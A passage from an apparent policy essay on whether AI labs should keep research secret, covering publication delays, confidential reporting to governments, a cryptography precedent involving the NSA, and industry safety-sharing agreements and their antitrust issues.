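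The belief that AI development has a finish line is usually used to argue for secrecy, but it is also a reason to inform governments. If the first lab to cross the line could make itself impossible to stop, governments would have to act before then, which requires knowing about the lab's research in time. Without a finish line, they could find out later and still correct the mistake. A lab that withholds its research because it believes in a finish line therefore has a weak case for refusing to show that research to governments or independent assessors who can keep it from rivals.

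Telling a few officials may not be enough. Kokotajlo worries that a company would tell the president about its secret project, and that the White House would then treat anyone who revealed it as a traitor. This would be harder if legislators and assessors who don't answer to the president also knew. The government also withholds information about AI. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but did not release it to the public.

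### Delays, confidential reports and shared safety work

A lab that publishes its methods after a delay keeps part of its lead over distant rivals while still letting outsiders build on its work. The cost depends on when a rival would have learned the methods anyway. At the usual estimate, each month of new methods is worth about 0.4 months of overall progress. A lab that publishes everything after a fixed delay would then lose this much of its lead:

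| Delay before publishing | Rival that would learn the methods after a year | Rival that would learn them after two months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 months | 0.8 months |
| 3 months | 3.7 months | Nothing |
| 6 months | 2.4 months | Nothing |
| 9 months | 1.2 months | Nothing |

A three-month delay is enough if the lab worries only about its closest competitors. Against a distant rival with plenty of chips, the lab would lose over two months of its lead even with a six-month embargo like the one reported at Google DeepMind. The table assumes that rivals can use a method the day they read about it, so the real losses are smaller.

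Delaying publication works less well for safety findings. If models double in ability every four months, a safety method published after a six-month delay reaches other labs when their models are nearly three times as capable as the ones it could have protected at the start of the delay.

Confidential reporting is faster. In the cryptography case, the companies told the government, which warned the public without explaining how to exploit the weaknesses. But the companies then had to rely on officials to decide who learned more. Soghoian thinks the American process for deciding whether to keep a security flaw secret favours secrecy over safety. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk. He also wants NIST, the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, to speak for the government instead of the NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them.

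Reporting also gives the government a chance to control the research. Soghoian cites a Reuters article that said the NSA had already made the labs stop their AI cryptography research and had proposed rules for resuming it. He thinks telling them to stop is unwise and won't work. A lab that expects the government to shut down the projects it reports has a reason to report less.

A confidential report also has to reach people who can fix the problem. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks security flaws found with AI and passes them to the government and to companies that run critical infrastructure. According to Commey, it had begun accepting reports, but the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone fixed the flaws. Those figures would show whether secrecy was preventing harm or only delaying it.

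Labs could share findings on safety methods with each other without publishing them. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord also calls for each company to have an outside auditor, though Gan notes that it doesn't require the results to be made public. *On closed-door AI safety research* proposes a stronger check, in which auditors bound by confidentiality would see all of a lab's safety research and certify that the lab was sharing enough.

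Regular meetings between competitors can raise antitrust concerns. Gan distinguishes agreements about safety standards from agreements about prices or output, but doesn't claim that exempting safety agreements from antitrust law would be harmless. A private exchange also leaves out academics, small companies and the Chinese developers whose open-weight models anyone can download. A lab that fears an accident anywhere has little reason to keep a safety method from these groups unless the method would also make their models much more capable.
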